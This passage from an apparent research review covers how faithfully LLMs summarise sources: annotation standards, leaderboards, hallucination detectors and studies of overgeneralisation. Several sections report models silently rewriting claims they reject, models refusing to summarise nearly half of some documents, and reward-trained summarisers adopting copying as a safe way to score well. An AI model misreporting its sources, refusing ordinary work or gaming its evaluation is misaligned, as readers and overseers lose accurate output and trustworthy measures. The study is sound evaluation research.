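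Some of the benign examples are more debatable. One source reports how many students at the University of Mississippi come from elsewhere or belong to minorities, and the summary says the university has a diverse student body. Bao and colleagues call this a reasonable inference, but it is an assessment that isn't in the source. Readers with different ideas of diversity could draw different conclusions from the same figures.

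Eleven annotators labelled 750 summaries, with two or three people on each. They worked alone, then discussed their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 for the clear classes, faithful and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 when benign additions were included as a third class, and to 0.582 when questionable cases were the third class instead. Before the discussions, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

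The choice of standard also changed which models ranked best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted hallucinations in 48% of its summaries, which tied it for third place among ten models. When benign and questionable cases counted too, its rate rose to 83% and it dropped to seventh. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate rose only from 44% to 61%, and it moved from second place to first. These rates are for deliberately difficult cases, but they show that a model can make relatively few serious errors and still add a lot that isn't in the source.

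Ding and colleagues object that the FaithBench definitions are too vague to apply consistently, and they relabelled several sentences to make the point. One passage said that this was the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and a summary called it the 2014 prize. Every FaithBench annotator had marked the sentence as consistent with the passage, although a reader would need outside knowledge to get the year. True additions are apparently easy to overlook. Another of their corrections is less convincing. Turkey said that a jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changed this to Syrian airspace. The FaithBench annotators unanimously rejected the sentence, but Ding and colleagues call it ambiguous because of the word "its", even though Turkey's own airspace is a much more natural reading.

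VeriGray's labels are easier for a third person to check, since each out-dependent sentence comes with a web page, whereas what counts as "welcome" depends on the reader. But FaithBench accommodates doubts that VeriGray doesn't handle well. For example, people differ on whether the rounding in "almost 3 hours" is acceptable, even though no fact is missing and the phrase has only one reading.

### When the source is wrong

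The VeriGray definitions assume that the document doesn't conflict with what is known about the world. If the two conflicted, their union *D* ∪ *E* would be contradictory and so logically imply every sentence, and nothing could count as fabricated. But real documents contain errors, and a summary that mentions one must either repeat it or depart from the source.

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. A model asked to summarise the essay describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period. That description is correct, but a teacher who relied on the summary would think the student had got it right.

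To find out how often this happens, Li and colleagues altered names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts and asked models to summarise them. One method added random noise to a name's embedding and replaced the name with the word whose embedding was nearest to the result. The other had GPT-4o choose a plausible substitute of the same type, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. They counted a silent correction when the summary contained the original name and not the altered one.

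The overall rates look low because most altered names didn't appear in the summaries in either form. The table also gives silent corrections as a share of the altered names that a summary mentioned, whether in the original form, the altered form or both. These shares are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Nearest word: all names | Nearest word: names mentioned | GPT-4o's substitute: all names | GPT-4o's substitute: names mentioned |
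|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.9% | 33% | 2.5% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 32% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8% | 19% | 1.5% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% | 20% | 1.9% | 6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.9% | 6% | 1.5% | 5% |

Within each family, the larger models made more silent corrections, presumably because they knew more of the facts. The lower rates for GPT-4o's substitutes may be more realistic, because the nearest-word method replaces even a full name with a single word, which can look like a slip that any editor would fix.

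Silent corrections were also much more common near the start of a text. GPT-4o restored 11.8% of the names altered in the first quarter and 1.0% of those in the last. Much of this gap exists because summaries rarely mention names from the end of a text. Among the altered names that GPT-4o mentioned, it restored about 41% of those in the first quarter and 21% of those in the last. An instruction to use only the given text and no "interior knowledge" roughly halved the rate of silent corrections for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o on the nearest-word texts.

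Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whole claims instead of names. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one made a claim models tend to accept, such as that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other made one they tend to reject, such as that infants should sleep on their stomachs. Each of 22 models and training checkpoints summarised every document in one sentence. The measure was

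gap = faithful summaries of accepted claims (%) − faithful summaries of rejected claims (%)

The gap was positive for every model, ranging from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap (99.0% against 66.7%), while GPT-4o scored 99.1% against 78.6%. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 26.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B. There was almost no gap on contested political, moral and scientific questions.

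Training seems to account for much of this. In the Tulu-3 70B model, the gap rose from 4.2 to 31.2 points during preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better-rated of two answers. When Zahraei and colleagues reran that stage for a smaller model and marked faithful summaries of rejected claims as the better answers, its gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

The description of this behaviour as silent fits some models better than others. On documents with dangerous, pseudoscientific or prejudiced claims, Tulu-3 70B reversed the claim without notice in 46.9% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.3%, but it refused to write a summary in 46.6%. Refusing leaves the reader without a summary but doesn't mislead them.

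Some readers would also think the scoring overstates the problem. A summary counts as unfaithful if it changes "confirmed" to "claims" or adds "according to the document". Yet Rashkin and colleagues use the same wording, "according to *P*, *s*", to test whether a source supports a statement. This matters most for the 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation that seven of the models also summarised. When asked directly, these models were unfaithful in 37% to 46% of cases, but reversals almost disappeared and most failures were hedges of this kind. It may be more accurate to write that an anonymous post "claims" something.

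Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, found that false input hardly affected faithfulness. They gave nine open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and asked for sentences that expressed them. Some lists were true, and others had wrong names and dates swapped in. The false lists lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and the larger models were generally more faithful than the smaller ones. Models did occasionally correct a false fact without saying so. For example, Llama 4 Scout was given the year 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain and wrote 1620.

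Those figures come from Kimi K3, an LLM judge that agreed fairly well with human labels. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less with those labels, put the difference at 0.18 points for the same sentences. A poor choice of judge could therefore have produced a clear but mostly spurious effect. This is less of a worry for Zahraei and colleagues, at least when judging whether a summary was faithful under their rules, because their judge matched the majority of five people on all 100 outputs they checked.

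Part of the disagreement probably arises because many of the Czech and Slovak facts were obscure, and a model can't correct an error it doesn't recognise. Even the best model correctly sorted the lists into true, false and fictional only 54% of the time. But obscurity can't be the whole explanation, since the large and medium-sized models stayed about as faithful to lists they had themselves classified as false. The kind of claim may explain the rest, because swapped dates are less likely than medical or racist falsehoods to trigger habits learned in safety training. A rate measured on one kind of error is therefore weak evidence about the rate for another.

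Instructions had equally varied effects. Kochelka and colleagues found that telling models to treat the lists as authoritative changed almost nothing. In tests by Zahraei and colleagues, an instruction to report only what the document states raised GPT-4o's faithfulness to rejected claims by 17.5 points but lowered the scores of five of the fifteen models that received it. Without the instruction, Gemma 3 12B often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note that it was false, which counts as faithful. The instruction banned all comments, and Gemma's faithfulness on claims involving social prejudice fell by 26 points.

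### Strict and permissive standards

A strict standard accepts only what the source alone supports, while a permissive one also accepts true additions, or at least those that rely on common knowledge and help the reader. There is a good case for the permissive standard in ordinary writing. Adding the name "Joe Biden" misleads nobody, and a short explanation can save readers from looking something up. A strict checker would flag both, and people who see many trivial warnings may start to ignore the serious ones.

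But the permissive standard makes verification harder. In *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) built test summaries by adding descriptions to names in accurate summaries. One version calls Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", and another calls it "a city in America". The news article supports neither description, so a person who has only the article can't tell which is true. They would need a second source for every addition, as the VeriGray annotators did. An LLM judge can use its stored knowledge instead, but the judges that Qi and colleagues tested were weakest on true additions.

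Someone also has to decide whose knowledge counts as common knowledge. In a trial run, Bao and colleagues found that many passages required knowledge of European sports terms that their annotators lacked. They removed those passages, which a company checking thousands of summaries can't do.

Under a strict standard, the checker needs only the source, and two checkers with different backgrounds are more likely to agree. Checking still takes work, because showing that nothing in a long document supports a claim means reading all of it. People may also apply the standard less strictly than they intend, accepting a summary with an unsupported sentence because its other sentences are supported. *Averaging Bias* compares human verdicts on whole summaries with LLM judgments of each sentence. In two of four datasets, the human verdicts followed the average of the sentence judgments more closely than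 the rule that one unsupported sentence fails the summary. This was true for each of the five LLM judges used. The other two datasets gave mixed results.

The better standard depends on what the summary is for. The teacher needs to see the student's mistakes, and a doctor reading extracts from clinical notes needs the symptoms the patient reported, even if they make no medical sense. Someone who asks whether it is safe to drink bleach needs a true answer, whatever the retrieved document says, and Zahraei and colleagues exclude such questions from their argument for faithfulness. A newspaper reader may be glad of the note about Belfast, but even a true addition is a problem for someone following a citation, because the cited page won't contain it.

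A writer can often satisfy both standards by keeping additions separate from the summary. If the report of the asthma trial gives 212 participants and the clinics' records show 221, the writer can report 212 in the summary and give 221 in a marked note that cites the records. A checker can then compare each figure with its source.

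## How do summaries go beyond their sources, and how often?

Most summaries don't mark their additions, which may change a finding's scope, certainty, cause, size or time, or introduce a new detail. The table gives an example of each, using the invented asthma trial of drug X.

| What changes | Sentence in a summary | What the source supports |
|---|---|---|
| Population or scope | Drug X reduced night-time symptoms in children and adults with asthma. | The trial included only adults with mild asthma |
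| Certainty | The trial proved beyond doubt that drug X reduces night-time symptoms. | One trial found a difference |
| Cause | Symptoms fell because patients slept more deeply. | The source gives no mechanism |
| Quantity | Patients on drug X reported far fewer symptoms. | They reported fewer, by an unstated amount |
| Time | Drug X keeps symptoms down for years. | The trial lasted 12 weeks |
| Added detail | Patients took drug X as a tablet. | The source doesn't mention the form of the drug |

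Real summaries often make several of these changes at once. One medical abstract reported that, among women who had diabetes during pregnancy, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk". The switch to the present tense makes the claim general instead of limited to the women in the study, and "lowers" turns an association into a cause.

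### Overgeneralised research findings

That example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. Half of the 200 abstracts came from medical journals such as *The Lancet*, and half from journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. Four of the models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2, were already old by the end of the study. The other six were current when tested in March 2025.

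They called a conclusion "generalised" if it had at least one of these features:

- It was a *generic*, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no word for how many, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied.
- It recommended an action, such as offering a treatment.

Any other conclusion was "restricted". Two people coded the texts, and a third, who didn't know where each text came from, independently coded 100 of them. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from 0.79 to 0.95.

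Peters and Chin-Yee report that the three worst models (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B) overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Each figure is the percentage of summaries with a generalised conclusion minus the percentage of source texts with one. For example, 20% of the medical abstracts and 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them had a generalised conclusion, which gives 45%.

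A second measure, which is easier to interpret, counts the summaries that introduced a generalised conclusion when the abstract had none. The table shows the results for the newer models on the 100 medical abstracts. Since 20 of these already had a generalised conclusion, the highest possible count is 80.

| Model | Simple prompt | "Step by step" prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
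| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

With the simple prompt, LLaMA 3.3 broadened 71 of the 80 restricted conclusions. These models rarely narrowed a conclusion, and none did so more than seven times with any of these prompts.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because none of its versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. The evidence for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weaker than that suggests. Its summaries had generalised conclusions 40% of the time, twice the rate in the abstracts. ChatGPT-4.5's rate was almost the same, at 41%, but they list it among the models that overgeneralise because its difference from the abstracts was statistically significant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was not.

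The accuracy prompt, which told models not to introduce any inaccuracies, appears to have backfired. Across the models, it raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant when they try not to, but they did not test that explanation. Zahraei and colleagues found similarly uneven effects when they instructed models to keep to the source on claims that models tend to reject.

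Lowering the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word, worked better. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7. But many chatbot websites don't let users change this setting, so the remedy is mainly available to people who use a model through its programming interface.

The comparison with human writers used 100 medical articles summarised both by NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors, and by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds differ from frequencies, so if 20% of the human summaries had a generalised conclusion, about 55% of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times as many.

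The models also differed widely, which the combined figure does not show. The published regression results imply odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo accessed through its API, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek. The human writers were experts addressing other experts, and they generalised about as often as the articles did. Other human writers, such as university press officers, might have overgeneralised more often.

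### Is a broader statement always an error?

Summaries have to leave out some details about doses, dates and subgroups. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that scientists often have good reason to generalise and that simple statements help the public. They used the scope of the original text as their standard, reasoning that someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the text concludes. They did not judge whether any particular generalisation was justified.

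That is a reasonable standard for faithfulness, but their coding measures the form of a sentence better than it measures lost information. One DeepSeek summary said a study had concluded that bariatric surgery "is associated with" fewer obesity-related cancers in adults with obesity. It changed little except the tense, keeping the population and the comparison with other patients and attributing the finding to the study. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug dulaglutide "is an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion specified two weekly doses, a comparison with a placebo and a period of 26 weeks, and it reported that body mass index did not change. The dulaglutide sentence is much more likely to mislead a doctor, but the coding counts both as overgeneralisations. It could also miss a past-tense sentence that drops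 important limits, such as "drug X relieved asthma".

Differences in journal style also explain part of the result. Of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, 88 already had a generalised conclusion, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. GPT-4 Turbo produced 33 more generalised conclusions than the 200 abstracts contained, and 30 of those came from the medical half. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the whole increase came from the medical half. Leading medical journals tend to report results in the past tense, and the models may partly have been switching to the present tense common elsewhere. A change of tense wouldn't explain why LLaMA 3.3 omitted the dulaglutide doses.

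The results also describe models from 2025 and earlier. The newer models in the study mostly did worse than the older ones, but that doesn't show how later models behave.

### How readers interpret "statins reduce cardiovascular events"

The change of wording matters mainly if readers take generics to apply beyond the people in one study. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 192 laypeople and 240 experts, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. Participants read 18 conclusions from recent papers. Each conclusion had three versions: a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version, and a hedged version with "might" or "the study suggests". Every participant saw six of each kind and rated how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to read more about it, share it or use it. ChatGPT-5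 and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the same questions 50 times each.

People rated a generic claim as applying less widely when it was in the past tense, by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, averaged over all groups. Tense therefore affects how people understand a finding, which partly answers the objection about journal style. People also found the past-tense versions slightly more credible, so writers do not need to exaggerate to be believed.

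The groups differed in how broadly they read the generics. Psychologists rated them 0.32 points lower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points lower, while ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points higher and DeepSeek 0.53 points higher. ChatGPT-5 also rated the generics more than a point higher for credibility. A scientist who writes "statins reduce cardiovascular events" may therefore mean something narrower than the public understands, and the models' ratings were even further from the scientists' than the public's were.

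Peters and colleagues then asked how best to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Of the human participants, 64% chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment" and only 6% chose the generic. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its answers, often because it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. DeepSeek mostly agreed with the humans.

ChatGPT-5's preference fits the pattern that Peters and Chin-Yee found in earlier models, which suggests that the pattern persisted in the next generation. But these ratings don't show that models hold beliefs about generics, and 50 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 50 people. The experiment also didn't test whether the same models wrote more generics in their summaries.

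### The trade-off between new wording and faithfulness

Copying is the simplest way to avoid broadening a conclusion. An early experiment at OpenAI arrived at this solution by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 to write summaries that people liked. Human raters repeatedly chose the best of four summaries, and a second model learned to predict their choices with a score *r*. The summariser then learned to maximise

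*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log[π(*y* | *x*) / ρ(*y* | *x*)]

where *x* is the document and *y* the summary. The last term compares the probability of the summary under the model in training, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. It penalises the summariser for drifting too far from the original, and β sets the size of the penalty.

After training on about 60,000 comparisons, the models became what Ziegler and colleagues call "smart copiers", mostly reproducing whole sentences from the document but skipping irrelevant opening text. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to those from a simple program that copied the first three sentences. The instructions told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was a safe way to earn a good score. Some raters may also have checked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy.

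Training on human preferences can also make summaries less faithful, as it did in the Tulu-3 70B model. The effect depends on what the training rewards.

A copied sentence may be too long or too technical for readers, who often want a summary because the original is hard to follow. Rewording can introduce errors, but it is not in itself a sign of carelessness, since human researchers also reword a lot. Copying does not always prevent errors either. *Not too long do read* reports that some model outputs reproduced text memorised in training rather than text from the source.

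Newer measures try to identify when a model rewords too much. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, compare a model's summary with a human-written one for the same document. Let *c*ₛ be the share of the model's words that occur in the source and *c*ᵣ the share for the human summary. Their abstraction ratio is

AR = (1 − *c*ₛ)³ / (1 − *c*ᵣ)³

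A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means the two summaries contain the same proportion of new wording, and a higher ratio means the model's summary contains a larger proportion. Katwe and colleagues also calculate the ratio for pairs of adjacent words and label a summary "high risk" for hallucination if this word-pair ratio exceeds 2.

They tested four older summarisation models on 100 news articles. BART copied heavily, with 97% of its words appearing in the source. Pegasus reworded more, and 22 of its 50 summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles received the high-risk label, but nobody checked those 22 for unsupported claims. On average, 83% of the words in that collection's human summaries appear in the source, against 75% for Pegasus. Those averages give a ratio of about 3.2, because the formula's cubing magnifies a modest difference. A good paraphrase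 could therefore receive the same label as a fabrication. The ratio can identify summaries whose style differs from the human one, but it can't measure how much faithfulness a model loses by rewording.

### Where errors occur in long summaries

In *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that errors tend to accumulate near the end of long summaries. They had Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o mini summarise documents of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Short summaries were 100 to 200 words, while long ones could be up to 30% of the document's length.

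To locate the errors, they used an LLM to split each sentence into simple facts. A detector then compared each fact *a* with every sentence *d* of the document *D* and kept the best score:

score(*a*) = max over *d* in *D* of Entail(*a*, *d*)

Here Entail is the detector's estimate, from 0 to 1, that *d* supports *a*. The scores were averaged within each fifth of a summary. For long summaries of 8,000-token Wikipedia texts, Llama's average fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Across all document lengths, its last fifth scored 0.03 to 0.12 below the average of the other four. The decline was smaller in short summaries but appeared in every model except Mistral, whose last fifth sometimes scored highest.

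One possible explanation is that summaries put the main points first and leave minor details, which are easier to get wrong, until the end. Yang and colleagues tested this on news articles with human-written summaries. The human summaries scored lower in the middle but recovered at the end, while Llama's scores kept falling. As Llama's summaries grew longer, it also attended more to the text it had already written, whereas Mistral's attention stayed roughly even. This is consistent with the idea that a model gradually relies less on its source as it writes, but a comparison between two models can't show that the shift in attention caused the errors.

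The scoring method may exaggerate the decline. It compares each fact with one source sentence at a time, so a claim that correctly combines several passages can score poorly, and closing sentences often combine passages. The scores also depend heavily on the detector. GPT-4 rated 79% to 87% of whole sentences from Llama's long summaries as faithful, well above the averages from the first method.

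Summarising 7,000-token documents in chunks and then merging the summaries reduced the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0. A method that strengthens the document's influence on each word raised the scores of the first four fifths but left the last unchanged at 0.64. Chunking probably helps because the model never has to write very far from a fresh piece of source text.

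### A case from hospital records

Medical records are a difficult test of summarisation, since a patient's file may contain hundreds of notes and a wrong detail can affect treatment. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports on a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises electronic health records. They examined 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters in a seven-hospital group.

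An automated detector split each summary into small, claim-like units of content and checked them. Bodanki and colleagues developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared its results with physicians' judgements on another five, where they matched for 96.95% of 295 units. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, or about seven of the 60 units in an average summary.

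Even this high level of agreement leaves considerable doubt about the rate. If the detector disagreed with physicians on 3% of all units, the physicians' rate could be from about 9% to 15%, depending on whether the detector mostly raised false alarms or missed errors. Five summaries are also too few to show how the detector performs on unusual patients.

The article itself is an example of a summary that is more certain than its evidence. It first gives the rate at which the detector flagged units, then describes nearly one in eight facts as "fabricated", though some flagged units may have been correct and others may have been misreadings of a real note. The headline also turns a share of facts into a share "of time".

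The tool used an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. This may not be a fault, since many notes in a hospital file repeat one another, but a summary can be faithful to the notes it used and still omit something vital. When the tool summarised the same record twice, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but fewer than half were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

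### What the leaderboards measure

Public leaderboards are the most convenient source of error rates because they test many models on the same documents. But leaderboards differ in their tasks and detectors, so rates from different leaderboards can't be compared directly.

Vectara, a company that sells AI search and hallucination detection, runs the best-known leaderboard of hallucination rates in summaries. Its own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In November 2025 the company replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, including technical manuals and texts of up to 32,000 tokens. Rates rose sharply as a result, even for models that had not changed, and were higher for longer and more complex articles.

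*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Vectara and several universities, describes a second leaderboard, FaithJudge, which uses an LLM judge whose prompt includes summaries that people have already annotated. Google's FACTS Grounding tests longer answers based on a supplied document. Several LLM judges first reject answers that don't properly address the request, then check whether everything in the remaining answers comes from the document (Google DeepMind, 2024). The final score is the average across the judges.

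The table gives some of the published results, including those listed in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) and *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025).

| Leaderboard | Scored by | Measure | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, November 2025 | HHEM | Summaries judged unfaithful | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.3%; Gemini 3 Pro 13.6%; GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 10% |
| FaithJudge, 2025 | One LLM judge with annotated examples | Outputs judged unfaithful | Gemini 2.5 Flash 6.3%; GPT-4o 15.9%; Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.1% |
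| FACTS Grounding, 2025 | Several LLM judges | Answers that pass both checks | Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% |

All of these models predate 2026, and their developers have since released newer ones, so the figures are better evidence about the leaderboards than about current models. Gemini 3 Pro failed 13.6% of the time on Vectara's leaderboard and 31% on Google's, where an answer can also fail by not addressing the request. A small, cheap model beat several of the most capable ones on Vectara's leaderboard, so general ability is a poor guide to scores there.

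The instructions may partly explain that result. Vectara tells models to use only the passage and adds "Do not infer". A model that wrote "more than 200 people took part" in the asthma trial would break this rule, even though the source supports the sentence. The leaderboard also leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and reports them separately, because a model could otherwise improve its position by declining difficult articles.

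Length matters too, since one unsupported claim can be enough to fail a whole summary. If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, the probability that a summary of *n* claims contains at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of claims contain an error, about 10% of summaries with ten claims would contain at least one, as would about 26% of those with thirty. A model that writes longer summaries can therefore have a higher share of summaries with errors without being less careful. The hospital figure of 11.79% is a share of claims, so it indicates a much less reliable tool than a similar figure on Vectara's leaderboard, which counts summaries. At that rate, with about 60 claims in each summary, almost every summary would contain at least one flagged claim.

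## How does software compare a claim with its source?

The error rates on leaderboards come from *detectors*, programs that label claims or summaries as supported or unsupported. The detectors in this section compare the summary with the source and use no information from inside the model that wrote the summary. The earliest ones counted shared words. Later ones compared answers to questions or estimated whether one text implies the other. Most current detectors are small models trained for the task or LLM judges.

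### Counting words and names

For years, researchers mostly scored summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that compare a summary with one written by a person. The program lists every sequence of *n* words in each text and counts the sequences that occur in both. If *p* is the share of the summary's sequences that also occur in the human text, and *r* is the share of the human text's sequences that also occur in the summary, then

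ROUGE-*n* = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, show the weakness of word-overlap scores by comparing "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" with "I am not writing my paper in Vancouver". The sentences have opposite meanings, but their ROUGE score is 0.93 for single words and 0.77 for pairs of words, because ROUGE gives "not" the same weight as any other word. Measuring overlap with the source removes the need for a human-written summary, but it has the same problem.

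*SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021) used a simpler detector, which checks only names, as a baseline. It flags any person, place or organisation in a summary that doesn't appear in the document. This can catch an invented name such as "Nigel Goldsmith". Among the asthma sentences, it would probably flag only the one about Scandinavia, which is true, and accept "drug X improved lung function", which contains no new name.

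### Asking the same questions of both texts

Wang and colleagues proposed a detector called QAGS, which works as follows:

1. Software picks ten names and noun phrases from the summary as possible answers.
2. A model writes questions that have those answers, about 100 in all.
3. The program discards duplicates, very short questions and questions that a second model can't answer, then keeps the 20 most probable.
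4. The second model answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source, by selecting a stretch of text.
5. The program scores each pair of answers by the words they share, from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.

According to one summary of a rugby report, Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. When asked who had scored it, the model answered "Kevin Sinfield" from the summary and "Joel Moon" from the source. A second question, about who was sent to Leeds, had an answer in the summary but none in the source. A third, about a number of matches, had the answer "six matches" in both. The first two questions score 0 and the third scores 1, for an average of 0.33. A reader can use the mismatched answers to find which parts of the summary to check.

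But the last step, comparing the answers, depends on shared words, so "placebo" and "dummy treatment" would count as different. The questions also come only from the summary, so they don't cover details it left out. For example, "Drug X relieves asthma" might produce the question "What relieves asthma?", and a model would probably answer "drug X" from either the summary or the source. Question-based detectors were also slow. Laban and colleagues timed two of them at 23 and 34 documents a minute, and their own entailment-based method at over 400.

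### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Implication is close to the definition of support, but early classifiers were usually trained on pairs of single sentences and performed poorly on whole documents.

Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a classifier called FactCC to read a whole document and one summary sentence. They had no large set of labelled summaries, so they made training examples from news articles. For a supported example, a program took a sentence from an article and either kept it or translated it into another language and back to reword it. For an unsupported one, it swapped a name, number or pronoun, or added or removed a "not".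 For example, "snow was predicted" became "snow wasn't predicted", and a debt of $12.6 million became one of $3.45 million.

These edits imitate the most common mistakes of summarisers in 2019, which mostly paraphrased single sentences. None of the edits widens a conclusion or invents a mechanism, so FactCC's training data contained no examples like "drug X relieves asthma". Laban and colleagues found that FactCC did well on its own test set but poorly on several others.

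SummaC, a method developed by Laban and colleagues, splits the source and summary into sentences and uses existing classifiers to compare every source sentence with every summary sentence. The table shows the entailment scores for one example.

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Source sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
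| Source sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Source sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest score | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simpler version of SummaC takes the highest score in each column, which represents the best support for that summary sentence, and averages the results:

score = (1/*N*) Σⱼ maxᵢ *E*(*i*, *j*)

Here *E*(*i*, *j*) is the entailment score for source sentence *i* and summary sentence *j*, and *N* is the number of summary sentences. The example scores 0.67, and the grid shows that no source sentence supports the third summary sentence. A classifier that processed the whole document and summary at once scored the example 0.91 and missed the error. A second version of SummaC uses all the scores in each column, because a single high score may occur by chance.

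The grid can fail when a claim depends on more than one source sentence, as can the scoring that Yang and colleagues used on long summaries. The claim "Patients on drug X reported fewer night-time symptoms, but their lung function did not change" is faithful to the asthma report, but neither sentence of the report implies all of it. Comparing blocks of two sentences solves this only when the two source sentences are next to each other.

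### Splitting text into single facts

A summary sentence can also contain several claims, only some of which the source supports. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies written by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Their method splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. In the automated version, a language model does the splitting, a search program finds relevant passages in a trusted source, and a model labels each fact. The score is the share of facts that the source supports:

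FActScore = supported facts / all facts

Min and colleagues used Wikipedia as the source, but the same procedure works with a single document. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version.

The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. The first two assumptions are doubtful for a medical summary, where people may disagree about whether the source supports a generalisation, and a wrong dose matters more than a wrong clinic. The score also ignores omissions, so a model can raise its score by writing less.

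The score also depends on how the program splits the text into claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared claims produced by ChatGPT with claims written by people. The number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT produced more in 48 of those 66. If one of four claims is unsupported, the score is 75%. If the program splits one of the supported claims into three, the score rises to 83%, although the text hasn't changed.

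### What splitting can lose or add

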